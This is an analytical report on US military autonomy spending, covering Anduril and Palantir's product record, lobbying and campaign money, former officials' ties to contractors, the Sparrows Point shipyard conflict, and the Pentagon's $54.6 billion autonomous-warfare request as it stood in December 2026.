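"We do fail… a lot," Anduril wrote after the reports in November 2025. It called the failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and said the stories clearly came from competitors, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Madeline Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, defended the company, arguing that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield.

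Hart's argument works well for the Fury, which first flew about two months after the engine damage. It works less well for the Altius, because a failed test is no longer just a step in development once customers depend on the product. Anduril had called the Altius battle-ready, sent it to Ukraine and delivered it to Taiwan before the two crashes in Florida. In at least one crash, an aircraft had released the drone in flight, which is how Schimpf says the company designed it to launch. Two crashes don't prove that the drone is unreliable, and Anduril says it has flown for more than 2,000 hours.

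Schimpf says that when he asks customers whether they want an imperfect product now or would rather wait another year, they almost always take it now. That can be a reasonable choice in wartime, provided the seller has been frank about the faults.

### The Army's headset

The most expensive disappointment was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset from Microsoft, which doesn't depend on venture capital. The Army began developing it in 2018. Later prototypes of the headset, which isn't a weapon, use AI to detect, track and classify objects.

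In a 2022 trial, most soldiers reported physical impairment, such as nausea or eyestrain, according to the Pentagon's testing office. Toh and Ayoub write that the partnership never produced an effective prototype. The Army cut the programme back and so avoided most of the planned cost. The case suggests that pressure from investors isn't the only reason military technology disappoints. It also gives the Army a good reason to let ordinary soldiers try a product before buying it in bulk.

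The Army kept the idea of a headset and transferred the contract to Anduril, whose version uses Lattice to warn soldiers of airborne threats. Anduril has since won a $159 million deal for night vision and mixed reality, according to Particle.news' *Anduril CEO Says Incumbents Are 'Fighting Dirty' as Failures Spur Scrutiny*. The Army may have a lasting need for a headset, or it may be reluctant to abandon the project after so many years.

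### Products that kept their promises

Anduril claims it can deliver in two years what would take a prime contractor five. The Fury comes close to supporting this. It first flew in late October 2025, which the company says was 556 days after development began (Cushman, 2025, *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*). In June 2026, about 26 months after development began, the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build their competing designs.

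This is better evidence for fast engineering than for autonomy. The Fury's first flight was semi-autonomous, and six other companies will compete to develop the programme's autonomy software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026).

Lattice has done better against drones than it did with the Navy's boats. In November 2025 the Army chose it for a system that detects and intercepts drones, and OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) lists a news report of a perfect score in a test. That score is hard to interpret without the number of targets and the amount of jamming. Garfinkle describes Anduril's counter-drone and air defence business as established, and reports that American forces were deploying its systems during the 2026 war with Iran. Autonomy succeeds more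 readily in open sky than over a jammed battlefield on land, perhaps because shooting at objects in the sky is close to the job that the Phalanx gun has done for decades.

### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside the companies and their customers can say how often most of these products fail. Ukraine treats the effectiveness of weapons as a state secret. Taiwan's army confirmed receiving 131 Anduril drones in 2025 but wouldn't discuss their performance. The Air Force's special operations command confirmed the November demonstration of the Altius but declined to say more. Anduril told Reuters how many hours the drone had flown but didn't share the results, and Reuters couldn't establish how many test flights had failed.

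The public evidence is also too poor a sample to produce a failure rate. People leak failures because they are alarming, while companies issue press releases about successes. One such release, Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), describes Lattice repeatedly passing the position of an underwater vehicle to Navy operators within seconds.

Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon has enough access to proprietary systems to monitor how well they perform. Goussac and Boulanin warn that hype can obscure what military AI can do, and they want buyers to remain able to test suppliers' claims independently.

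Palantir's Morris suggested at the British hearing that the ministry could run competing AI models through thousands of scenarios instead of depending on "how good the sales pitch was". It might learn, for example, that a model works well in general but fails when the drone flies over desert at a certain height. The companies wouldn't have to reveal their code.

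## How do contractors influence Congress and the Pentagon?

Contractors promote their products to politicians and senior officials as well as to the people who evaluate weapons. American rules require some of this contact to be disclosed. The disclosures are good evidence that a company reached people with power over what the military buys, but much weaker evidence that it changed a purchase, because they don't show what officials would have done otherwise.

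### What lobbying reports reveal

Each quarter, a company with its own lobbyists must disclose roughly what it spent, which subjects and bills it lobbied on, and which parts of the government it contacted, but it doesn't have to disclose what it asked for. It must also list relevant government jobs its lobbyists used to hold.

Anduril (2026) reported spending $460,000 on lobbying from April to June 2026 and named six lobbyists. They lobbied on both annual defence bills for fiscal 2027, and their defence topics included "unmanned and autonomous systems", rocket motors and acquisition policy. They contacted the House, the Senate, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the White House budget office. Anduril therefore tried to influence the bills that fund autonomous weapons, but its report does not show whether it wanted a larger order, a looser testing rule or a change to one word.

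Lockheed Martin and RTX spend far more in total. In 2025 each spent slightly less than in 2020, according to Toh and Ayoub, while Palantir's spending had about doubled and Anduril's had about tripled. The order changes when one divides each company's lobbying by its defence revenue:

| Company | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of defence revenue | Lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
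| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $154 | $4.18 million |
| RTX | $10.6 million | $303 | $3.86 million |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $4,870 | $2.08 million |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $1,860 | $460,000 |

The 2026 figures for the two prime contractors come from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and Palantir's figure comes from the political data service Legis1 (2026).

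Palantir's 2025 total in the table is probably too low. Legis1's quarterly figures for April to December alone add up to $4.48 million. The site congress.wiki, which compiles the filings, lists four reports totalling about $6.0 million. On that total, Palantir spent about $6,600 on lobbying per million dollars of defence revenue.

Even on the lower figure, Palantir spent more than thirty times as much as Lockheed Martin relative to its defence sales, and Anduril spent twelve times as much. Both ratios are well above the median for the 100 largest federal contractors of fiscal 2016, which, according to POGO's earlier figures, was about $760 in lobbying and donations per million dollars of contracts. One would expect this of companies whose valuations depend on future sales.

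Part of the gap comes from the difference in company size, though. Any company that wants to follow the defence bills needs a few lobbyists, whether it sells $900 million of equipment a year or $76 billion. If Anduril's sales doubled and its lobbying stayed the same, its ratio of lobbying to sales would halve.

The ratio also mixes different kinds of business. Anduril's lobbyists work on border surveillance and export rules too, and Palantir sells to civilian agencies. Palantir's revenue from all US government customers was $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal* (2026). That implies about $486 million in the same quarter of 2025, over half of the $903 million that Toh and Ayoub found in defence contracts for the whole fiscal year. Dividing by defence revenue alone therefore overstates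 Palantir's lobbying relative to the size of its business.

Above all, the ratio can't measure what lobbying achieves. A company that lobbied for years and won nothing would have a higher ratio than one whose lobbying won it a huge contract. The studies of whether connections win contracts are much better evidence of lobbying's effects.

POGO's *Top Military Contractors Poised to Profit from $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget* (2026) cites data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, showing that 10% more organisations lobbied on defence in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The prospect of a larger budget presumably drew some of the newcomers.

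### The AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Most of this lobbying doesn't seem to be about weapons. POGO connects the rise to the prospect of regulation and cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. In the second quarter, OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the AI labs were also talking to Washington about antitrust law in October. Companies don't have to break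 down their lobbying spending by topic, so outsiders can't calculate the military share.

Anthropic's lobbying also shows why the military share should not all be counted as a push for autonomy. The company spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It was fighting the Pentagon at the time over limits on the military use of its models, so some of the money may have gone to defending those limits.

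### A rule that favours autonomous towers

None of these filings links a provision on autonomous weapons to a particular company's request. The closest case is Anduril's work on the southern border. Toh and Ayoub report that the company has put up more than 300 surveillance towers there, at a cost of around $861 million. The towers use Lattice to detect and track people, so agents don't have to scan the footage.

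In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation law that included billions of dollars for border technology. The act forbids spending that money on surveillance towers unless Customs and Border Protection has tested and accepted them as autonomous. This helps Anduril against companies whose towers need a person to watch the screen.

Anduril listed the act and the autonomous tower programme among its lobbying topics for the second quarter of 2026. But the act was almost a year old by then, so the listing can't show who suggested the condition. The border agency also had its own reason to want the condition, because autonomous towers free up agents for other work.

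Showing that the company influenced the bill and won an order as a result would require a dated request from the company, drafts of the bill from before and after that request, and an order that depended on the new wording. As with General Atomics' trips for congressional aides, there is a record of the company's interest but not of its effect.

### Campaign money

Companies can't give their own money to candidates for Congress, but their employees can donate directly or through a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations and passes them on in limited amounts. Palantir's PAC reported spending only about $42,000 in the first seven months of 2026 (Employees of Palantir Technologies Inc. PAC, 2026), roughly 1% of what the company spent on lobbying in the first six months.

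Palantir disclosed that its PAC chose to give $5,000 each on 4 September 2025 to Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, and Ken Calvert, who chairs its defence subcommittee. The PAC also gave $3,500 to a PAC linked to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Donations of this size hardly affect an election, but they may get a lobbyist into a fundraising event that the member attends.

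Contractors and their executives also give to Democrats. Pete Aguilar, the third-ranking House Democrat, accepted nearly $90,000 from the PACs of defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin and RTX, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War*. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, gave $3,500 to Katherine Clark, the House Democratic whip. Donors who support leaders of both parties probably want to be heard whichever party wins, which makes it harder to attribute any particular decision to their money.

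Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, AI investors and companies set up one called Leading the Future to oppose candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment". Its backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale. Toh and Ayoub note that Lonsdale co-founded Palantir and that he and Andreessen invested early in Anduril, so both stand to gain from military sales as well as light regulation.

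Its model is Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted stricter oversight of the industry. His defeat showed other members that opposing a rich industry can be politically dangerous, so a super PAC can influence them without asking them to vote a certain way.

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than six times what the four contractors in the table spent on lobbying in 2025. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes an industry with competing visions of AI, and tens of millions of dollars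 going to both support and opposition.

The super PAC Leading the Future chooses its opponents by their position on AI rather than by party, so the Democrats' victories in the House and Senate don't measure its success. Its win rate would also be a poor measure, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

Any effect on weapons would also be indirect. A member who won with the industry's help, or fears its opposition, might vote against limits on AI in general, including military AI. No vote on military AI, and no weapons purchase, can yet be attributed to this money. If the draft rules on autonomous weapons that a Senate committee approved in 2026 come to a vote, researchers could compare the votes of members the super PACs helped with those of similar members they didn't help.

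### Factories

Anduril has factories in Mississippi and Georgia and has announced plans for more in Ohio and Rhode Island. Toh and Ayoub think the company may be imitating the way prime contractors spread their work across congressional districts. A shipyard planned for Maryland would extend Anduril's operations to six states, including California.

The choice of sites doesn't prove a political motive. Rocket motors can explode, so a company has good reason to build them on empty land, and a shipyard needs a harbour. State governments also compete for factories. But a plant creates the same local interest whatever the reason for its location.

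So far, no member of Congress is publicly known to have rescued an Anduril product that the Pentagon wanted to drop. The military's demand for drones is growing, so there has been little need to. The Global Hawk's supporters became most active after the Air Force tried to stop buying it. If Anduril's orders fall, it will become clearer whether its factories attract similar support.

Under Kurth's follow-on imperative, the government might keep buying the aircraft a factory makes even if a rival had better software, and it would get whatever autonomy came with them.

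### Advisers from industry

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to strengthen American leadership in AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law, with support from both parties, according to Toh and Ayoub.

Commission recommendations that later became law are much closer to proof of influence than a lobbying report is, because anyone can compare the published recommendation with the law. But Congress set up the commission to get advice on AI, and it might have adopted some of the same ideas without it. A law also may not lead to a purchase. If Congress tells the Pentagon to train more AI specialists, for example, those specialists may later ask for autonomous drones, or they may find that a drone doesn't work.

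In mid-2025, the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a specially created detachment of the Army Reserve. They were Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. They advise the Army on its plans for AI and on how soldiers can use it in combat.

The Army says the advisers won't be involved in its contracts with private companies. Toh and Ayoub reply that their advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products. If an adviser convinces the Army that every headquarters needs software to combine its data, Palantir is an obvious supplier, even if the adviser never mentions it.

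The advice might also be good, since few serving officers know as much about building AI. Outsiders could judge it better if the Army published what the four recommend. Without that, outsiders know that the four have access but not what effect it has on purchases.

Marc Andreessen advised the second Trump administration on candidates for defence and intelligence posts. Helping to choose an official could affect many purchases over several years, but the influence would be harder to trace than lobbying for a single contract, because the official would make each decision without the adviser's involvement.

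### People who change sides

In September 2025 the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, as under secretary of the Army. He oversees the Army's business operations and acquisition strategy. Toh and Ayoub report that he has said he will stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's financial interests and forfeit his remaining stock in the company.

Six months after Obadal's confirmation, the Army signed its agreement with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion. There is no public evidence that he took part. The Army had given Palantir a similar agreement in the summer of 2025, before he took office, so it didn't need him to come up with the idea.

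Recusal works better for decisions about one company than for general policy. Obadal could properly help decide that the Army should buy more commercial products, which would benefit Anduril along with its competitors. That policy might well be right, and his time at Anduril may have taught him why, but an official who had spent those years testing weapons might worry more about what the Army gives up by adopting it.

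More people move from congressional staff jobs to contractor lobbying than the other way. Lockheed Martin's 16 in-house lobbyists in late 2025 included former staff of the House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Legis1. The newest of Anduril's six lobbyists used to advise Senator Dave McCormick and work for the Senate's homeland security committee. An older record, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Anduril Industries, Inc*, lists a former staff director of the House Appropriations Committee among Anduril's outside lobbyists.

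Legis1 reports that Palantir's outside lobbyists in 2026 include a former aide to Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. Former aides know when the committees write each part of a bill and which staff member will draft it, so they can get a company's argument to that person in time, whether or not the argument is good.

Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana who chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, has also gone to work with Palantir. EconoTimes reported in November 2026, days after Democrats won control of Congress, that Tester had told NPR he has an advisory agreement with the company. He described the agreement as "not lobbying" and said he expects to focus on government services.

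Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave office, so Tester can't lobby it until January 2027. The law doesn't stop them from advising a company on whom to approach and what to say. Such advice generally doesn't appear in lobbying reports, so the reported totals understate what companies spend on influence.

Palantir's immediate problem in the new Congress is its work for the immigration authorities, not weapons. Democrats have questioned that work, and Senator Ron Wyden's office has said it will seek further answers. Tester's contacts could help the company with this problem without changing what the military buys.

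### The president's son and the shipyard

In October 2026 President Trump and Anduril announced a $6.6 billion shipyard at Sparrows Point, near Baltimore, to make components for the Navy's Virginia-class submarines. The Navy will support $2.9 billion of the cost and Anduril will invest $3.7 billion (Lee, 2026, *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election*). Trump said the government would own about 40% of the yard (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*).

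Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, is a partner at 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has said the firm invested $50 million in 2025. That was 2% of a $2.5 billion funding round, according to ABC News' *New shipyard announced amid earlier Democratic concerns about potential conflicts of interest* (2026). ABC had called the stake major in an earlier report, but it then corrected errors in that report and described the stake as relatively small.

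Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 1789 Capital in August that it had an "uncanny ability" to pick companies about to benefit from the administration. The firm's lawyers answered that "political association is not a substitute for evidence". A spokesperson said that a three-person committee makes the firm's investment decisions and that Trump Jr. isn't on it.

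The White House declined to comment, Lee reported. A Pentagon official told ABC News that investors and political connections play no role in its funding decisions. A spokesperson for the president's two eldest sons said they don't seek to influence any government decision. Luckey defended the investment, saying a firm shouldn't have to avoid successful companies because one of its partners is related to a politician.

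These facts establish a financial tie between the president's family and a company that his administration is paying, but not that the tie won Anduril the shipyard. Anduril has had federal contracts since 2019 and won substantial ones under both parties, so 1789 Capital can't explain its rise. The order of events doesn't prove that the tie won the shipyard either, because an investor who expected the administration to favour Anduril would have bought shares without anyone promising a contract.

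Even if the denials are true, an official who knows that the president's son has an interest in a company might favour it without being told to, or hesitate to turn it down, and might not admit it. This makes the conflict of interest a problem even if neither 1789 Capital nor the president's sons do anything to influence the decision.

The government's share in the yard creates a further conflict of interest. If the Navy later finds a better or cheaper supplier, switching would hurt the government's own investment.

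The deal is weak evidence about autonomy because the yard's announced purpose is to make parts for crewed submarines, although Trump said it would build autonomous ones as well. Democrats in Congress have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate awards to companies linked to the president's sons. An investigator looking at the shipyard deal would want to know when the Navy first asked for more capacity to make these parts, whether other companies could compete to provide it, and who chose Anduril.

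## What drove the request for 54.6 billion dollars for autonomous warfare?

Congress gave the Predator, the Global Hawk and the Reaper money that no service had asked for, but in April 2026 the push came from the Pentagon's leaders. They asked Congress for $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The amount exceeded the Marine Corps' entire request of $52.8 billion, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site.

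### From Replicator to DAWG

DAWG took over from Replicator, the 2023 programme that was meant to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025. The Pentagon wanted the drones particularly for the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

Replicator missed its target. DroneXL (2026) quotes a *Washington Times* review from November 2025 that concluded the programme "seems to have fielded only hundreds, not thousands". The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. A few days after the review, the Pentagon said it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio to DAWG, which belongs to Special Operations Command.

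This could suggest either that cheap drones needed more money and a more powerful sponsor, or that the Pentagon should find out what went wrong before spending more. Spending did not rise at first. The Pentagon had requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, and DAWG received less than half that sum in fiscal 2026.

### What the money would buy

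Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the Pentagon's ordinary budget request. That alone would be more than four times what DAWG received in fiscal 2026. The other $53.6 billion was to come through reconciliation.

In October 2026 Hegseth appealed for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. He was almost certainly asking again for the $53.6 billion the Pentagon had already requested. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists that whole amount, under the name Drone Dominance, as part of the $350 billion that the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation. News reports disagree about whether the two requests were the same, and Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treated them as separate.

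| Part of the Drone Dominance request | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and "industrial signal" | $16.9 billion | Unmanned systems for air, land, sea and underwater |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | Defences for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, containers and transport to supply the drones |
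| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software that lets systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

Only about 8% of this money is labelled "autonomy", and more than half would go to logistics and to defence against drones. The 8% is a minimum, because some of the unmanned systems in the first row would have autonomous functions too. But the overview doesn't give the number of systems that could choose their own targets or the number that would need a pilot.

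The increase of more than 24,000% in DAWG's budget also exaggerates the growth in spending on autonomy. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, and that DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion would be $10.7 billion a year.

Totals for the whole Pentagon give a fairer comparison. It asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it asked for roughly four times as much, about $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", DefenseScoop reported. That total happens to be close to DAWG's, but it covers different things. It includes the $39.2 billion of Drone Dominance money that isn't for counter-drone systems. About $15 billion is outside Drone Dominance, so if the two years' categories match, autonomy would get slightly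 more than the 2026 request even without the reconciliation money.

The Army has a much cheaper plan to buy drones in large numbers. In December 2025 it announced it would spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 small drones for combat units, Oliverio reported. That is just under $3,000 each. The Army expected tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. At the same price, the $1 billion in DAWG's ordinary budget could pay for another 340,000.

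The Army's price shows that the Pentagon can buy simple drones in very large numbers for far less than $53.6 billion. But it is a poor guide to what DAWG needs for the Pacific, where drones would have to travel much farther and would need ships, bases and supplies.

Officials have also described the purchases in ways that are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon put DAWG's entire request in its research budget. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended this by saying that drones change within weeks, and that with research money "you just typically don't buy a large lot of one particular thing", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Six months later Hegseth promised hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones within the year, and eventually millions. Both statements could be true if the Pentagon kept changing models,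 but so many models would make it harder to train soldiers and supply spare parts.

### Why officials chose reconciliation

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief budget official, said reconciliation gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology.

The White House's reasons were more political. Its budget office wanted to separate Republican priorities from "Democrat waste" and avoid matching increases in civilian spending, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. An ordinary spending bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, but a reconciliation bill could pass with Republican votes alone. One did in July 2025, providing more than $150 billion for defence.

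Appropriators from both parties objected to the use of reconciliation. At a hearing in April 2026, Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials that such funding "bypasses the annual appropriations process", through which Congress oversees spending. He argued that if the programmes were as critical as the Pentagon claimed, they deserved full scrutiny. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, called the approach "a dangerous precedent" and complained that the Pentagon had no contingency plan, MeriTalk reported. They were mainly discussing Air Force and Space Force programmes, but their argument applies at least as well to DAWG, which depended on reconciliation for 98% of its request.

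Appropriators also had their own influence to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains that the armed services committees, not the appropriations committees, write the defence part of a reconciliation bill. The 2025 law also lacked the usual document linking each provision to a budget line.

CSIS notes that the reconciliation request put about 70% of its money into accounts that the Secretary of Defense's office manages, with little public information about what they would pay for. This lets officials adapt as technology changes, but it makes it harder for Congress to check what they buy. In the summer of 2026, Democratic senators asked why the Pentagon needed more money when it still hadn't committed some of what it got in 2025.

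### A command for drones

While Congress argued about the money, the Pentagon and the Senate were both planning new commands to use it. In April 2026 Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon create a smaller command for autonomous warfare under an existing one. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the annual defence policy act that would allow a full Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star general or admiral.

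A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the proposal for a new command followed years of debate about how to centralise drone operations. The command would help the military "integrate and go fast", and would later hand the work of preparing unmanned forces to the services. It would have special authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA 27*. Federal Budget IQ reported that the House committee's bill had no similar provision.

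On 30 September Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* that Hegseth argued Ukraine had shown the need for an adaptable system rather than any one type of drone. The command would bring buying and operations together so that soldiers and engineers could keep changing their equipment.

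A Pentagon memorandum of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command, which is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but Vincent reports that, under the memorandum, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. Money is another obstacle. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

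Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted in an article that Common Dreams republished that the Senate's version would "act as a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law-firm blog for contractors, presented a similar prediction about Hegseth's earlier plan as good news. It told companies that a permanent command would provide a lasting home for requirements and "sustained demand".

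If they are right, future requests for autonomy will be harder to interpret, because a command that exists to use autonomous systems will ask for more of them, and its requests will look like evidence of operational need. But the Predator nearly failed because no service would sponsor it, and a dedicated command would solve that problem.

Other critics doubt that a central command would help the troops. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute expects many robots to become part of soldiers' personal equipment and wants the services to distribute them to the lowest-level units. David Deptula, who runs the Mitchell Institute, argued that central control could make autonomous systems less responsive to the commanders who need them. Contractors help fund the institute, though his argument would do little to help a company hoping to sell to a single large customer.

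### Where the request stands in December 2026

By August, three of the four congressional committees that handle the defence budget had released their bills. None included any of the $350 billion, according to McDougal's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans*. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) gave DAWG $1 billion, the amount in the ordinary budget request.

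The same bill included $493 million for more Black Hawk helicopters and $456 million for more Chinooks, crewed aircraft that the Pentagon had wanted to cut back. Byron Callan, a defence analyst, gave a likely reason in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. He said that programmes like DAWG's "don't employ a lot of people who vote", and that existing production lines would probably matter more to Congress. The jobs incentive that once protected the Global Hawk seems to have worked against autonomy here. The helicopters are an imperfect example because the Pentagon later said it was open to reconsidering the cuts.

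Republicans also cut the defence money they planned to pass through reconciliation from $350 billion to $60 billion. In July the House took the first step towards a reconciliation bill by passing a budget resolution with the lower figure. The Senate put off its vote on a similar resolution. McDougal expected the money to go mainly to priorities from the administration's request for the war with Iran, especially replacing munitions.

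Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who leads DAWG, told an industry conference that he didn't know whether he would get the full amount. He was most concerned about getting nothing, because DAWG would then lose momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me'*.

Democrats then won the November elections, and Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become Speaker of the House on 3 January 2027 (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). A reconciliation bill must pass both chambers, so Republicans have only a few weeks left to pass one without Democratic votes. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). DAWG is therefore very unlikely to get its $53.6 billion through reconciliation.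 Congress could still put some of it into an ordinary spending bill, but that would need a deal between the parties.

Even the $1 billion may arrive late. The government is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the most likely outcome is another stopgap, probably lasting into February or March. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon generally can't start new programmes or increase production unless Congress makes an exception.

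In late November the White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) gives examples that include missile defence, counter-drone systems and a new battleship, but not DAWG. The White House said more Pentagon requests would follow.

The Senate's drone command depends on the defence policy act, which is part of the same negotiations. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has taken a procedural step towards combining the act with the stopgap. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, strongly opposes such a package, and Speaker Mike Johnson would prefer a separate vote on the policy act, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Quote of the Day*. Senate Democrats also want limits on offensive operations against Iran in return for new Pentagon money.

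### How strong was the military need?

Officials justify the request by pointing to Ukraine and the war with Iran. Marks warned that an enemy can use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that drones at that price had destroyed radars worth millions. These examples are good reasons to spend on counter-drone defences, which made up about a quarter of the Drone Dominance request. They are weaker reasons to buy attack drones, and Ukraine's own use of attack drones is a better argument for that.

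There is little public sign that units asked for spending on this scale. The most specific account of users' experience came from Marks, who had visited a Special Forces exercise in Alabama. The soldiers were operating six to eight kinds of drone, each requiring different skills, and Marks concluded that the military needed to pick one or two and standardise them. This is a real gap, and common control software might fill part of it, but a need for fewer kinds of drone is not evidence of how many to buy.

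Outsiders also cannot compare DAWG's drones with the alternatives because, according to Marks, all of its systems are classified. The only public result, from Replicator, is discouraging.

The way the Pentagon divided the request is a better clue to its priorities. It requested only $1 billion for DAWG in the ordinary budget, where the program had to compete with tanks, ships and aircraft. It requested the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, on top of that budget, so no other program had to give up money for it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, acknowledged in June that without reconciliation the department would have to decide how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones.

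This doesn't prove that the Pentagon considered the larger sum unnecessary. The Pentagon also relied on reconciliation for Patriot interceptors, which it badly wanted. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute said the reconciliation request was not a list of lower-priority extras. Officials had seen reconciliation work in 2025 and may have expected it to work again.

The size of the overall budget probably encouraged a large request. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Congress that his service had cut the E-7 radar aircraft when officials were planning for an $890 billion Pentagon budget. When the total grew, the Air Force had room to restore the aircraft. A total of $1.45 trillion would also have made room for many drones, although no public document shows that officials chose DAWG's figure on that basis.

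There is also evidence that the Pentagon requested the money before it had a full plan for using it. When Hurst presented the request, he called DAWG a "pathfinder" that was still "finding the best technology". Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems more than two months later, and announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Harrison thought the Pentagon could cut the request to $10 billion for the first year "and not really change their plan at all", since it meant to spread the money over five years. The Pentagon had an outline of a plan, including the number of sites it wanted to protect, and Congress may have seen more in classified documents. But the public overview lists $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems without a quantity or price for any of them.

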